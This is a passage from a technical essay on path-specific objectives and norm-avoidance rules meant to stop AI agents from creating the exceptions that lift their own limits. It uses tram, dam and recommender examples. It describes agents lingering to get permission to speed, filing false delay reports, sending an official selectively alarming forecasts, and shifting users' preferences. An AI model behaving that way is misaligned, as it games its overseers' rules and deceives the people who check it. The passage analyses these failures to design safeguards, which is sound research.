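### Simulators and measured causes

Farquhar and colleagues intended designers to compute the objective in simulation, where a program can run the same case twice, which an experimenter can't do in the real world. The program runs the case with the default action and records the variable to be held fixed. It then reruns the case with the action under consideration, using the same random numbers. In their recommender experiment, computing the objective added less than 15% to the training time. For an agent that acts only in a game such as Pac-Man, the simulator is the agent's entire environment, so the computed objective is exact.

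A simulator of a real dam can match the trials and still give the wrong answer. The three programs below could decide whether the town is in danger, with $u$ and $w$ drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

| Danger if the canal is shut | Danger if the canal is open | Score for opening |
|---|---|---|
| $u < 0.2$ | $u < 0.6$ | 2 |
| $u < 0.2$ | $w < 0.6$ | 1.2 |
| $u < 0.2$ | $u > 0.4$ | 0 |

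All three reproduce the trial results. A programmer might choose one of them for convenience without noticing that the choice determines the score. The simulator helps only to the extent that its random numbers stand for things that vary from night to night, such as where the rain falls.

Measuring those things can help when there is no simulator. If a gauge upstream, beyond the controller's influence, shows whether the town would have been in danger with the canal shut, the designer knows the held value every night. The designer can then run trials with the canal open and count how often the danger is real on the nights when the permission applies. A record of signal faults would serve the same purpose for the tram.

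Even a rough forecast may be enough to determine the score. Suppose half of the stormy nights are forecast to be very wet. On those nights, the town is in danger with probability 0.4 if the canal is shut and always if it is open. On the other nights, the probabilities are 0 and 0.2. The overall figures are still 0.2 and 0.6, but now only one score is possible. On very wet nights, whenever the town would be in danger with the canal shut, it would also be in danger with it open. On the other nights, it is never in danger with the canal shut. The town is therefore in danger whether the canal is open or shut on two nights in ten, and opening the canal scores 2. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) develops a related idea, giving conditions under which a quantity that spans two actions equals a mixture of ordinary averages over groups that differ in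 a marker of susceptibility.

### Assumptions and bounds

Without such measurements, the designer can make an assumption about how the outcomes under the two actions are related, usually cross-world independence. In its basic form, this means that the outcome under one action, with the intermediate variable set to a given value, is independent of the value that variable would have had under the other action. Steen and Vansteelandt point out that structural causal models with independent error terms imply this assumption, so researchers can adopt it without noticing.

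It is not enough for the permission-only cut. Even with independent outside terms, the expected score is

$$\sum_{e,e'} \mathbb{E}[U \mid do(D=d, E=e, P=e')]\; P(E_d=e, E_{\bar d}=e').$$

Experiments can determine the first factor but not the second, which is the joint probability in the canal example. *Mediation analysis in longitudinal intervention studies with an ordinal treatment-dependent confounder* (Valtanen, Härkänen and colleagues, 2026) lists three further assumptions that earlier researchers have used to determine the second factor: that the witness's values under the two actions are independent, that the action can change the witness in only one direction, or that the effects add without interacting.

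For the canal, assuming independence gives a score of 1.2, but that assumption is hard to defend because the same storm would strike whether the canal was open or shut. The one-direction assumption, called monotonicity, gives 2. It suits the canal less well than an action like lingering, which can only make a tram later. Data can sometimes refute monotonicity, because if an action never prevents an emergency, emergencies must be at least as common with the action as without it. The canal passes this test, but that is weak evidence for monotonicity because the canal would also pass if it prevented every natural emergency.

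Monotonicity is also less useful when the witness has more than two levels. Valtanen and colleagues analysed a Finnish trial of 522 people at high risk of diabetes to find how much of a lifestyle programme's benefit came from weight loss. Healthier habits can reduce weight and can also reduce the risk of diabetes in other ways, so the habits are a witness. With three levels of healthy living, monotonicity still left one unknown number in each subgroup, and with four it would leave three. A threshold that depends on how many people are in danger could involve many levels, since the harm depends on the actual number.

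Assumptions across worlds can also fail in ways that no experiment on the variables in the diagram would detect. Robins and colleagues describe two hypothetical studies of ivermectin, which treats river blindness but can damage some patients' sight. In the first, a trial, researchers assign the drug at random and provide a clinic that treats this side effect. In the second, people decide for themselves whether to buy the drug, and there is no clinic. The question is how people's sight would fare if they chose the drug as they do in the second study but could also use the clinic.

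People who are keen on medical care are more likely to buy the drug and more likely to use a clinic. In the trial, keenness doesn't affect who gets the drug, and outside the trial there is no clinic to use. Neither study therefore shows confounding, and neither would a larger experiment that randomly assigned both the drug and the setting. In the mixed situation, though, keenness affects both who buys the drug and the treatment of its side effects, so the standard formula gives the wrong answer. The simple diagram has no recanting witness, so a designer who checked only for one would miss the error.

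A designer who doesn't want to rely on such assumptions can work with the full range of possible scores. For two events with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the probability of both lies between $\max(0, p+q-1)$ and $\min(p, q)$. For the canal, this range is 0 to 0.2. Robins and colleagues give bounds of the same form for direct effects when the intermediate variable and the outcome are both binary. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) derives bounds by linear programming without assuming cross-world independence.

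*Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (2026) is closer to the case of an agent that acts many times. It adds parameters that measure how far the data-generating process departs from cross-world independence. Setting them to zero gives the usual estimate, and increasing them shows how large a departure would overturn a conclusion.

An agent only needs to rank its options, so a range for the unknown number may be enough. If the canal's other benefits exceed 2 points, opening it is better whatever the unknown number is. If its other effects are harmful overall, leaving it shut is better. In between, the designer has to decide how much weight to give each possibility, and a cautious designer could use the lowest score consistent with the trials.

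### Changing the question

Another response is to replace the score with a quantity that experiments can determine. Robins and colleagues split an action into components that one could, at least in principle, vary separately. In their cigarette example, they suppose that nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other components of smoke don't affect blood pressure. A smoker of nicotine-free cigarettes would then have the blood pressure of a non-smoker and all the other effects of smoking. This is the mixed outcome a researcher wants, and a future trial could test it directly.

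Lingering also has components. The tram holds its doors open, which lets more people board, and it leaves late. The full cut is meant to score the benefits of waiting without the lateness, and the company could observe those benefits if the tram opened its doors a minute early instead. But the method doesn't remove a recanting witness. For the permission-only cut, one component of opening the canal would have to endanger the town and another would have to determine the danger that counts towards the permission, with both acting through the same river. Robins and colleagues note that when two components affect the same variable in this way, further interventions on the variables in the diagram don't identify the effect.

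*Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) and *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) estimate the effect along a different path, the one that reaches an intermediate variable directly, without passing through the witness. Both methods can handle some unmeasured variables. For the tram, they would isolate any direct influence on the permission, such as radioing a false report of a delay. A designer could use this estimate to remove the incentive to lie about being late, but the incentive to be late would remain.

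Shrier (2024), in *Recanting witness and natural direct effects*, argues that when there is a recanting witness, the standard formula for a direct effect no longer corresponds to any question a researcher would ask in ordinary language. That objection has less force here because the permission-only cut has a plain meaning. The rule treats the controller as if it had left the canal shut, even though the town may really be in danger.

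The most direct substitute is the recanting twin. In *Recanting twins*, Vo, Williams and colleagues (2024) replace the witness in one of its two roles with a random draw from its distribution, so experiments no longer need to measure both of the witness's values in the same case. They designed the method to avoid a flaw in earlier substitutes, which could show an effect along a path even when the path affected nobody.

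*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (Le, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well recanting-twin effects approximate the original path-specific effects. The paper proves that the two agree exactly in a linear model when the witness and the later variable don't interact. It then simulates 320 settings with interactions and with effects that could run in opposite directions for different individuals. Depending on the scenario, the two methods gave different signs for an effect in 5% to 43% of settings. They ranked the paths differently in 15% to 56% of settings according to the abstract, but the detailed results include one scenario with 59.7%. Disagreement depended strongly on the correlation between the witness's values under the two actions, which can't be estimated from any data.

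The parameters in these simulations don't represent any particular application, so the percentages are little evidence of how often a designer would go wrong. But the canal example shows how serious a wrong sign could be. With a twin, permission is drawn afresh and granted with probability 0.2 whatever the weather. Leaving the canal shut then scores 10 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and opening it scores 10 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 1.2. Using the twin therefore gives an estimated gain of 0.8 points from opening the canal, whereas the true change is between a loss of 2 points and no change. The controller now has a reason to endanger the town, because on some nights that would have been safe, permission is drawn anyway and a real emergency then earns 10 points.

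### What a wrong estimate still gets right

The full cut tolerates estimation errors much better. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their ways of estimating the held value will sometimes be inaccurate, but point out that all of them remove the incentive to control it. Whatever number the designer uses, no path leads from the action to that number, so the agent can't raise its score by changing the real exception. Suppose the tram company believes that faults occur on three runs in ten, when the true rate is one in ten. Departing on time scores 11.8 and lingering scores 10.8. Both scores are too high by the same amount, so the tram still departs on time.

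A wrong estimate can lead to a wrong choice when the exception interacts with the action. Suppose that speeding is worth 9 points to a tram that has lingered, because it carries more passengers, and 6 points to one that hasn't. If faults occur with probability $q$, lingering scores $9 + 9q$ and departing scores $10 + 6q$, so the tram should linger only if $q$ is more than one third. If the company estimates $q$ at one half when it is actually less than one third, the tram will linger when it should depart. But it would make the same choice if lingering had no effect on lateness, so it isn't lingering to make itself late.

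The agent must still be unable to influence the estimate, so the company shouldn't keep updating the fault rate from the tram's own late arrivals.

The permission-only cut gives a narrower guarantee, that the agent has no incentive to obtain the permission however bad the estimate is. The emergency's other effects still count, and the canal example shows that a bad estimate can give the agent a reason to cause an emergency. Counting the emergency's harm offsets that reason. Opening the canal adds 0.4 to the probability of danger, so if each dangerous night loses more than 2 points, the harm outweighs the false gain of 0.8 and the controller leaves the canal shut.

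## Influence on the exception that remains

An agent with no incentive to bring about an exception may still do so while pursuing something else. For example, the tram that waits only to pick up more passengers is late on every run. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge right after their proof that an agent that is optimal under a path-specific objective may still systematically affect the delicate state as a side effect.

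### When another variable stands in

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) warned in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that removing an agent's incentive to control one variable makes little practical difference if another variable can act as its proxy. An incentive to control the proxy may lead the agent to the same decisions.

Armstrong and Gorman developed a similar worry into an objection. In their example, a program for a mobile game chooses opponents for new players and earns money when those players buy weapons. A player who loses to a stronger opponent tends to want that opponent's weapon. The designers don't want the program to distort players' opinions of the weapons, so they score purchases as if those opinions had not changed.

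This works if the choice is between a cheap sword and an equally good one that is flashier and more expensive. Players learn the same skills from losing to either sword, so with their opinions held fixed, the program predicts that they will buy the cheap one and gains nothing by showing them the expensive one.

Suppose the expensive weapon is a mace. A player who loses to it comes to overrate maces, but also learns something about how to fight with one. The two changes always occur together in the program's data, so it can't determine which one leads players to buy maces. If it attributes the sales to skill, which the designers left free to vary, holding opinions fixed makes no difference. The program keeps matching new players against opponents with maces, as it would if it were trying to manipulate their opinions.

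The same problem arises with the tram if the company learns the score from records instead of specifying it directly. Those records contain no examples of a tram that lingers and is still on time, because that never happens.

| | Tram on time | Tram late |
|---|---|---|
| Departed promptly | 10 | 16 |
| Lingered | never happens | 15 |

The path-specific score for lingering gives the missing case a weight of 0.9. The correct value for that case is 9, which produces the earlier score of 9.6. But a model that adds 5 points for lingering itself fits the records equally well, and it would assign the missing case a value of 15. Lingering would then score 15, and the tram would linger on every run. Any value above about 10.1 would have the same effect, so an overestimate of little more than a point brings the old behaviour back.

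A wrong fault rate did no such damage, because it raised or lowered both scores equally. Here the company is wrong about how the score depends on lateness, and the error favours lingering. Because the rule is written, the company can program in the fact that a punctual tram may not speed, and leave the model to learn only the rest. The game's designers don't have this option, and it would be harder for a company whose tram has learned from examples when the limit lapses.

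In reply to Armstrong and Gorman, Everitt agreed that an agent may influence a variable as a side effect, without an incentive to control it, especially when the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. He maintained that the concept of a control incentive still identifies an agent's instrumental goals, meaning the things it would pursue as a means to utility. To make the difference clearer, he and his co-authors changed the term from "control incentive", which Carey and colleagues had used in 2020, to "instrumental control incentive" in the version they published in 2021.

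Armstrong thought the danger was greater than the reply suggested, because an agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. The table supports him, because the tram with the wrong model behaves exactly like the tram with the ordinary objective, despite having no path from its decision through lateness to its score. The new name describes the guarantee more accurately but does not strengthen it.

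### A separate concept for side effects

Carey's 2024 thesis contains *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, a revised and extended version of the 2021 paper. It adds the concept of an impact incentive, which does cover side effects. The definition depends on a chosen baseline policy and distance measure. There is an impact incentive on a variable if, under every optimal policy, the variable's average distance from its baseline value exceeds some threshold.

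For the tram, let the baseline be a punctual departure and the distance be 1 when the tram's lateness differs from the baseline and 0 otherwise. If the extra passengers are worth 3 points, the tram lingers under the path-specific objective and its lateness differs from the baseline on nine runs in ten, so the average distance is 0.9 even though there is no instrumental control incentive. If the passengers are worth half a point, the tram departs promptly and the distance is 0.

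Carey also proves that a diagram admits an impact incentive on a variable if and only if the variable and some utility node are both downstream of the decision, though not necessarily on the same path. A path-specific objective changes which effects count towards the score, but the agent's action still affects the real exception. The diagram can therefore rule out side effects on the exception only if the agent can't influence the exception at all, or can't influence its own score, in which case it would have nothing to optimise.

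### Drift in a simulated audience

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this leftover influence in a simulated recommender system adapted from earlier work by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a neural network picks an article type for each of a sample of users. A user's chance of clicking depends on their interest in that type, and each click earns a point. Users who click become more loyal, so they appear more often in later samples. Users also become more interested in the types of article they see.

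Several networks learn in parallel to predict clicks. Every ten steps, the training procedure replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Without intervention, the networks gradually attract predictable users and make those users' tastes even more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences, but not their loyalty, as delicate, because a recommender may fairly earn loyalty through good service.

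They applied the path-specific objective when ranking the networks for replacement. Each network's score was calculated with preferences at default values, which they set in three ways:

- the preferences that users started with;
- the preferences that users would have developed if the recommendations had been random;
- a forecast in which each user type's favourite topic becomes slightly more popular at every step.

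Across 100 random seeds, all three defaults slowed the drift in preferences. The networks predicted clicks about as accurately as before, and loyalty changed at roughly the same rate, as intended.

Preferences still drifted, even when recommendations were random and nothing was learning, because these users come to like whatever they see. A network that predicts well speeds up the drift by showing the same topic more often, so some of the remaining influence comes from accurate prediction.

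An older method in the comparison moves networks between groups of users so that they can't benefit from the changes they cause. At first it seemed to work better, because it slowed learning and an inaccurate network causes less drift. Later it made the networks more accurate, and preferences drifted further. The three path-specific variants had similar accuracy, so their reduction in drift did not come simply from making the recommender worse.

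The experiment shows that an agent can lose its incentive to change something and still change it. Similarly, if every passenger who boarded a tram slowed it down a little, a tram that never lingered would still fall behind when it served its stops well. The experiment gives little evidence of how much drift would remain with real users, because Farquhar and colleagues built the drift into the simulation by assuming that people become more interested in what they see.

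Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that choosing a recommender system implicitly means choosing to change its users in particular ways. They want designers to estimate those changes before deployment. The same precaution would be useful for exceptions. A company could run the trained controller in simulation and compare how often its trams are late with how often they would be late by default. If they were late 100% of the time instead of 10%, the comparison would reveal the lingering, whatever the cause.

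### Stability

Whether the remaining influence matters depends on what Farquhar and colleagues call stability. A variable is stable if unintended influence on it is unlikely to do harm. They compare a variable that is stable but open to manipulation to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet.

They also draw a parallel with computer security. Some programs make users type a phrase such as "Delete my_repo" before deleting a project. This prevents accidental deletion but doesn't stop an intruder, who can type the phrase too. A secret password would guard against both. A path-specific objective suits things that are hard to damage by accident but easy to abuse on purpose, like a project protected only by the typed phrase.

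One example of ordinary behaviour that harms a variable is enough to prove it unstable. Proving stability is much harder, because if an agent can manipulate a variable, some sequence of actions will harm it, and an agent might perform that sequence for an unrelated reason. So no manipulable variable is stable under every possible behaviour, and a designer can only offer evidence that the harmful sequences are unlikely.

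Farquhar and colleagues think stability is a reasonable assumption for systems that can be isolated, such as the program that computes an agent's reward, and for things that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. Two years later, Carey still considered it an open question under what conditions a protected variable is robust to unintentional influence.

Exception conditions probably vary a great deal in how easily an agent can bring them about by accident. Lateness is unstable, since almost anything a tram does takes time. An emergency that threatens thousands of people is harder to cause by accident. The very high thresholds that many threshold deontologists favour give an agent the strongest incentive to create an emergency, but they also make an emergency less likely to arise as a by-product. In this respect, a path-specific objective is better suited to exceptions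 for catastrophes than to exceptions for lateness.

That advantage shrinks as an agent's ordinary work affects more people. An agent running a regional power grid could endanger thousands by disconnecting a line for routine repairs. One such accident could also do more harm than any number of late trams.

The hardest cases arise when the best action for legitimate reasons is also the one most likely to cause the exception. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a user who would be most interested in the content that would radicalise them. A dam controller could face a similar conflict if a full reservoir generated more electricity but left no room for a storm. Suppose the extra electricity is worth 2 points, and keeping the reservoir full raises the chance of danger to the town from 0.2 to 0.6. Under a full cut, which ignores every effect of the danger, the controller keeps the reservoir full. Under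 a permission-only cut, it counts the harm and lowers the water if the designer has valued that harm at more than 5 points, because the added risk then outweighs the extra electricity (0.4 × 5 = 2).

### Using an exception the agent has already caused

An agent with the published version of the objective recalculates its score at each decision, so it may take advantage of an exception it has already caused, as in the ice-cream experiment.

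Suppose the tram whose extra passengers are worth 3 points decides separately, once it is moving, whether to speed. It still lingers at the stop for the extra passengers. The permission to speed does not affect this choice, because it adds the same 0.6 points to either option. Once the tram is moving, it is late whether or not it speeds. A default calculated from that moment also has it running late, so speeding earns the full 6 points.

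In a hundred runs, this tram speeds a hundred times, as often as a tram with the ordinary score. If the passengers were worth half a point, it would leave promptly and speed about ten times. The objective changes the tram's reasons for lingering but doesn't limit how often the tram speeds.

It also makes the tram's plans a poor guide to its behaviour. At the stop, the calculation treats the tram as punctual on any day without a fault, so the predicted journey keeps to the speed limit. An inspector who examined only that prediction would expect no speeding on the nine days in ten without a fault, but the tram would speed on all of those days.

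Using such an exception is easiest to accept when it exists for someone else's benefit. An ambulance delayed by its own controller's routing error should still go through red lights, because otherwise the patient would suffer for the controller's mistake.

How often the tram is late also matters. Suppose the tram always tries to leave on time, but a glitch holds it at the stop on one run in a hundred. It will speed on about eleven runs in a hundred instead of ten, and the limit will still apply on the rest. But if the tram waits for passengers and is late on every run as a result, it in practice has no speed limit. If late passengers gain little from the speeding and pedestrians face more danger, the company has good reason to object, even though the tram never tried to be late.

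The company could count the harm from lateness in the score, so that the tram gains less by lingering. It could calculate the default from the start of each run, though that becomes difficult over a long day. It could also have the tram record that it caused the delay, and refuse it the permission when it did.

Whichever it chooses, the company must keep the rewards of an accident from influencing training. In the ice-cream experiment, a designer who kept the agent with the higher ordinary return would have kept the clumsy one. Likewise, if the tram company tried several controllers and copied those with the highest actual earnings, it could end up with controllers that are often late "by accident". Farquhar and colleagues avoided this in the recommender simulation by using the path-specific score to decide which networks to copy.

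### Reports, judgments and missing arrows

So far the permission has depended directly on whether the tram is late. In practice it would probably depend on a record, such as a dispatcher's log. The diagram then needs a variable for the record between lateness and permission. If the agent can affect what the log shows, the diagram also needs an arrow from the agent's decision to that variable.

Suppose the tram loses 2 points if it radios a false report of a delay, and the permission depends on what the log shows. The company can hold lateness at its default value and use that to work out what the log would show without false reports, or it can hold the log itself at its default value.

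| | Ordinary score | Only lateness held | Log held too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depart on time, honest log | 10.6 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Linger, honest log | 15 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Depart on time, false report | 14 | 14 | 8.6 |

Under the ordinary score, the tram lingers. If the company holds only lateness fixed, the tram stops lingering but files a false report on every run, because its decision can still affect the permission through the log. It leaves on time and reports truthfully only if the company also holds the log fixed. If the company held lateness fixed for other purposes but took the permission from the real log, even lingering would score 15 again.

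A permission-only cut gives the figures in the last column without a separate step for the log. It holds the permission itself fixed, so it blocks every route by which the tram could obtain it, including routes missing from the diagram. This is a practical reason to place the cut as close to the permission as possible.

However, holding either the log or the permission at its default also removes the tram's incentive to report real delays. If the default includes honest reporting, the score treats the tram as having permission after a fault whether or not it files a report. If filing lowers its score even slightly, the tram will not file, and the real dispatcher will not lift the limit. The company would have to reward accurate reports separately and find a way to check them.

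This is harder when the exception depends on human judgment. If an official uses the controller's forecasts to decide whether the town below the dam is in danger, the controller could obtain a declaration of emergency without raising the water, by sending only the most alarming forecasts, each of them accurate. To hold the declaration at its default, the designer has to estimate what the official would have decided after a balanced briefing. Farquhar and colleagues note that psychological states such as beliefs are hard to observe, and that in real settings it is often unclear which variables a diagram should contain.

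Data may not reveal a missing arrow either. In Carey's example, a decision $D$ sets a variable $W$ equal to $D$, and the utility is $W + D$. A second model could omit the arrow from $W$ to the utility and write the utility as $2D$. Both models predict the same data under every policy because $W$ always equals $D$, but only the first shows the incentive to control $W$. Everitt, Fox and colleagues make the related point in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that one can infer some incentives only from a causal model.

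The tram company could make this mistake if every tram that had filed a false report had also lingered. It could not then tell from its records whether a false report alone is enough to lift the speed limit. To find out, it would have to intervene, for instance by entering a false delay for a punctual tram and seeing what the dispatcher does.

Other people can create causal routes that a diagram of one agent's decision doesn't show. Carey points out that if others observe an agent's policy and respond strategically, incentives may arise that the single-agent criterion would have ruled out. Suppose regular passengers learn that late trams speed, and start holding the doors to get home sooner. They do this even when the tram tries to leave on time, so it is late under the default too, and the path-specific score permits speeding. The tram's policy of speeding when late has caused the delay,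 although no single decision to linger did. To detect this, the company would have to compare whole policies, perhaps by running some lines on which late trams never speed and checking whether passengers there still hold the doors.

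## Recording who caused the exception instead

A path-specific objective removes the gain from causing an exception but doesn't record who caused it. Alternatively, the agent can remember whether it caused an exception and be penalized for using one that it caused.

This approach comes from research on norm avoidance by Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*, who compared several remedies on a set of test problems. Alcaraz's thesis of 2026 traces the problem to work in the 1990s on the logic of obligation and permission, and gives a formal definition. It concerns steps on which the agent does what a norm forbids while an exception applies. Such a step is acceptable in either of two situations:

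- something outside the agent caused the exception, and the agent has no compliant way to reach its goal;
- the exception arose on a fully compliant path to one of the agent's goals, and no other compliant path would have avoided triggering it.

Any other such step is norm avoidance. As printed, the definition requires a step to meet both conditions. A driver who mounts the pavement because the road is completely blocked would then be engaging in norm avoidance, but the thesis treats the driver's action as correct. Its explanation and test cases fit the reading given here.

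The first condition extends the definition beyond deliberately triggering an exception. An agent that did not help cause the exception still avoids the norm if it uses the exception when it could have reached its goal without doing so.

### A test of responsibility

To apply the definition, the agent has to work out whether it caused the exception. For each norm $n$, state $s$ and action $a$, it learns an estimate $Q_D(s,a,n)$, which is 0 if the exception will never arise and −1 if it certainly will. The estimate assumes that the agent does its best to avoid the exception afterwards. The agent is responsible for the exception if, for some other available action $x$,

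$$Q_D(s,x,n) > Q_D(s,a,n).$$

In other words, it could have done something that made the exception less likely. It remembers the result for the rest of the run.

Learning agents usually add up what they expect to receive at each step. Alcaraz uses the lowest value along the path instead, because an exception may last for many steps. With a sum, a longer route would look worse just for being longer, and an agent that took it would count as responsible.

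For the tram, departing on time has an estimate of −0.1 and lingering has −1, so a tram that lingers is responsible for being late, even on a day when a signal fault would have made it late anyway. A path-specific objective would still give it the 6 points on such a day, whereas the responsibility test compares only the chances of being late, as estimated beforehand. The test is easier to estimate because each chance involves only one action.

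The test also has an implicit default, which is the available action that makes the exception least likely. This is a demanding standard. If the tram could have ordered maintenance that prevents every fault, leaving without it makes the tram responsible for a fault it did nothing to create. If late trams always speed, an agent that refuses to use exceptions it caused must order the maintenance whatever it costs.

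In a world with any randomness, two learned estimates will rarely be exactly equal, and even a tiny difference is enough to make the agent responsible. If one action has an estimate of −0.1003 and another −0.1001, taking the first makes the agent responsible, though the difference may be only noise. A designer would need to add a margin.

Another problem is that Alcaraz describes no way to clear the memory within a run, so a tram that lingered at eight in the morning could not speed after a genuine fault at five in the afternoon. The agent must also observe the memory, since a tram that lingered and a tram that met a fault may otherwise be in identical states.

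Alcaraz acknowledges that the test covers only one agent's own actions. Two trams could hold each other up at a junction, so that each is late because of something outside itself. A path-specific objective for a single tram would also miss this if the other tram would have blocked the junction anyway.

### Three ways to rank actions

Alcaraz proposes three decision rules that use the record. Each one ranks actions lexicographically, which means it keeps the actions that do best on the first criterion and uses the next criterion only to choose among those.

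| Rule | Criteria, in order |
|---|---|
| Lex | avoid violations; avoid using exceptions the agent caused; maximise reward |
| Lex-C | the first two criteria of Lex; reach as many goals as possible; do what the norm asks even when an exception applies; maximise reward |
| Lex-O | as Lex-C, but forgive the use of an exception that arose on the way to a legitimate goal |

A violation here means breaking a norm that is in force. The designer has to supply a list of goals for Lex-C and Lex-O, but not for Lex.

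If late trams always speed, all three rules make the tram depart on time. No number of extra passengers could change that, because reward only breaks ties. If the tram decides separately whether to speed, Lex lets it wait for passengers but then requires it to obey the speed limit. A path-specific objective that the tram recalculates at each decision would instead let it speed after every such wait.

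Lex also preserves the exception when the agent didn't cause it. A tram that left promptly and met a fault can speed and collect its 6 points. Under Lex-C and Lex-O, the same tram doesn't speed, because keeping to the limit ranks above reward and the tram arrives either way. The exception then has no effect unless the designer lists arriving on time as a goal in itself. Similarly, a parent driving a dying child to hospital would need "arrive quickly" listed as a goal.

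Lex-O differs from Lex-C when an agent has a second goal. Lex-O allows the agent to use an exception if the agent earlier took a step that was the best way to reach some listed goal, involved no violation, and was not expected to lead to the agent using an exception it had caused. By analogy, a person who adopted a dog out of love for dogs may walk it during lockdown.

Lex-O's verdict then depends heavily on which goals are listed. Suppose a security service lists both "identify every member of the plot" and "stop the attack". Watching the plot grow is the best way to reach the first goal. If only torture can then stop the attack, Lex-O permits it, and prefers waiting and then torturing to an early arrest that would achieve only one of the goals.

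### Six small cases

Alcaraz tests the rules on six small problems that differ in whether the agent caused the exception, whether another compliant path leads to the goal, and whether the path to a second goal triggers the exception. Two of the eight combinations are impossible because the path to a second goal can't trigger an exception that something else has already triggered. The table compares the three rules with a policy that only maximises reward.

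| Case | Behaviour that counts as correct | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An obstacle blocks a car's only route | drive on the pavement | right | right | right | right |
| 2. The same, but there is a longer legal route | take the longer route | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| 3. An energy system may buy from the national grid only if it has drawn less than the optimal amount from a shared pool | draw the optimal amount and buy nothing | wrong | right | right | right |
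| 4. The same, but sharing energy with neighbours is a second goal | share, then buy | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| 5. A tram can wait for passengers and speed, or leave on time | leave on time | wrong | right | right | right |
| 6. The same at a busy stop, where serving more passengers is a second goal | wait, keep to the limit and shorten the next stop | wrong | right | right | right |
| Total right | | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

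When a rule rated two paths equally, Alcaraz reported the worse one, so lucky tie-breaking does not inflate the totals.

In case 6, the agent has a good reason to be late but can still obey the speed limit, and it does so under all three rules. Case 4 is harder because the agent can buy energy only by using an exception that it caused. Under Lex and Lex-C, it shares with its neighbours and then buys nothing. Under Lex-O, it shares and also buys energy, because it drew less energy for its neighbours' sake.

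Alcaraz thinks the agent should achieve both goals, but says that anyone who disagrees could use Lex-C. By the standard of those who disagree, Lex-C would get all six cases right, and Lex and Lex-O would get five each. Buying seems reasonable if the agent has left itself short by being generous. But in Alcaraz's example, it stores the energy in case prices rise, which looks more like profiting from a loophole that it happened to open for a good reason.

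Nobody seems to have tried a path-specific objective on these cases, but some of the results follow from its definition. In case 2 the car would drive over the pavement if that earned more, because the objective removes only the gain from causing an exception, not the gain from using one that arose by itself. In case 4 the result depends on the default. The agent shares but doesn't buy if the default is to draw the optimal amount and keep it, and does both if the default includes sharing. The disagreement between Lex-C and Lex-O therefore becomes a disagreement about which default to use.

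The cases show how the rules differ, but they are weak evidence that any rule would work in practice. Alcaraz counts behaviour as correct if it reaches as many goals as possible while meeting the definition of norm avoidance, and designed the rules to meet the same definition. Lex-O's perfect total therefore mostly confirms that it works as designed. The outcome of every action is also certain, so the cases don't test how the rules handle noisy estimates. Alcaraz notes that the correct path may change when outcomes are uncertain, and suggests allowing a tolerance at each step of the ranking.

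The cases also don't reveal a fault in how the agent plans under these rules. In Alcaraz's learning formulas, the agent estimates future reward as if it will later take whichever action earns most, even if a higher criterion will rule that action out. Suppose a device stops punctual trams from speeding, while a late tram decides for itself. Lingering passes the higher criteria, because a late tram can still keep to the limit. The reward estimates are then 15 for lingering and 10.6 for departing, so the tram lingers. Once it is moving, the rules forbid it to speed, so it ends up late and with a reward of 9, less than the estimate for departing. Case 5 doesn't reveal this because a tram that waits there can only speed. The designer could fix the fault by estimating reward only over the actions that the rules will allow.

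### Larger problems and softer rankings

Researchers have since taught agents rules with exceptions in much larger environments, but without recording who caused the exception. In Pac-Man experiments published in 2026, Neufeld and colleagues trained neural networks for up to 20 million steps, but Pac-Man could not trigger the exception.

Their method could hold such a record, however. It describes each violation by a formula in temporal logic, which can refer to the order of events. A small automaton follows each formula during the run, and the network receives the automaton's state as part of its input. A designer could therefore penalise a tram whenever its run satisfies

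$$\Diamond(\text{linger} \wedge \Diamond\,\text{speed}),$$

where $\Diamond$ means "at some point from here on". The formula holds if the tram lingers and later speeds. The automaton would supply the memory that Alcaraz's test needs, but the designer would have to list every way of causing a delay, whereas Alcaraz's agent learns which actions make one more likely.

The same paper gives a reason to doubt strict rankings. An earlier method, from *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), ranked norms in strict order of priority. Neufeld and colleagues point out that a self-driving car whose first priority is to avoid collisions would never leave the garage, since every trip carries some risk. Lex has the same weakness. If waiting for a passenger slightly raised the chance of having to use an exception the tram had caused, the tram would leave the passenger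 behind, however valuable the wait was.

They replace the strict order with weights, so that a large improvement on a minor norm can outweigh a small loss on a major one. In one version of the game, moving back towards a strict order slightly improved compliance with the more important norm but made compliance with the other much worse. Weights would let the tram wait for the passenger, but would also let it cause an exception whenever the gain was large enough.

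### People who create their own defence

Criminal law has dealt with this problem for much longer. Someone who burns a field to stop a forest fire from reaching a town can plead that this was the lesser evil. *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense* (Robinson, 1985) considers what should happen if that person also started the forest fire.

American states had different rules. Colorado allowed the defence only if the situation arose "through no conduct of the actor", so a camper whose vehicle had started the fire would lose the defence even if nobody could have foreseen the accident. Other states withdrew it only from people at fault. A careless camper who burned the field would be guilty of arson, just like someone who had started the forest fire on purpose. It was also unclear whether the fault had to concern the defective part on the vehicle, the fire, the danger to the town or the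 need to burn the field.

The Model Penal Code, a template for state laws, included a provision meant to match the penalty to the fault. People who recklessly or negligently created the emergency lost the defence only for crimes that require no more than recklessness or negligence. But the provision left out people who create the emergency deliberately, so as Robinson reads it, they would keep a defence that a careless person loses.

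Alcaraz's test is closest to Colorado's rule because it requires no fault. It at least specifies that the agent must be responsible for the exception itself.

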